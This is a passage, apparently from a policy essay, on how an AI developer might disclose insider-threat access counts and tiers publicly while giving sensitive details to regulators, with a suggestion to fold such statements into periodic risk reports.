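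Delaney and colleagues would send reports on insider threats, including the headcounts, to regulators in a confidential annex, because information about a company's defenses can show a malicious insider how to get around them. That is a good reason to withhold the test results, the exceptions and the average number of open sessions, but a weaker reason to withhold the tiers. Employees planning a theft probably already know whether they need a partner, and an outsider can't work out who the six people are from the number alone.

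A company could reasonably compromise by publishing the scope, the tiers, the smallest group and the date, and giving the rest to regulators and auditors. If it worried about exact figures, it could publish ranges, such as "fewer than 10" for sole access, though readers would then miss an improvement from six people to four.

The company should update the statement regularly, since the numbers change whenever people join, leave or gain new rights. Delaney and colleagues include access counts among the figures developers should refresh in routine quarterly reports. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so it could include such a statement there.
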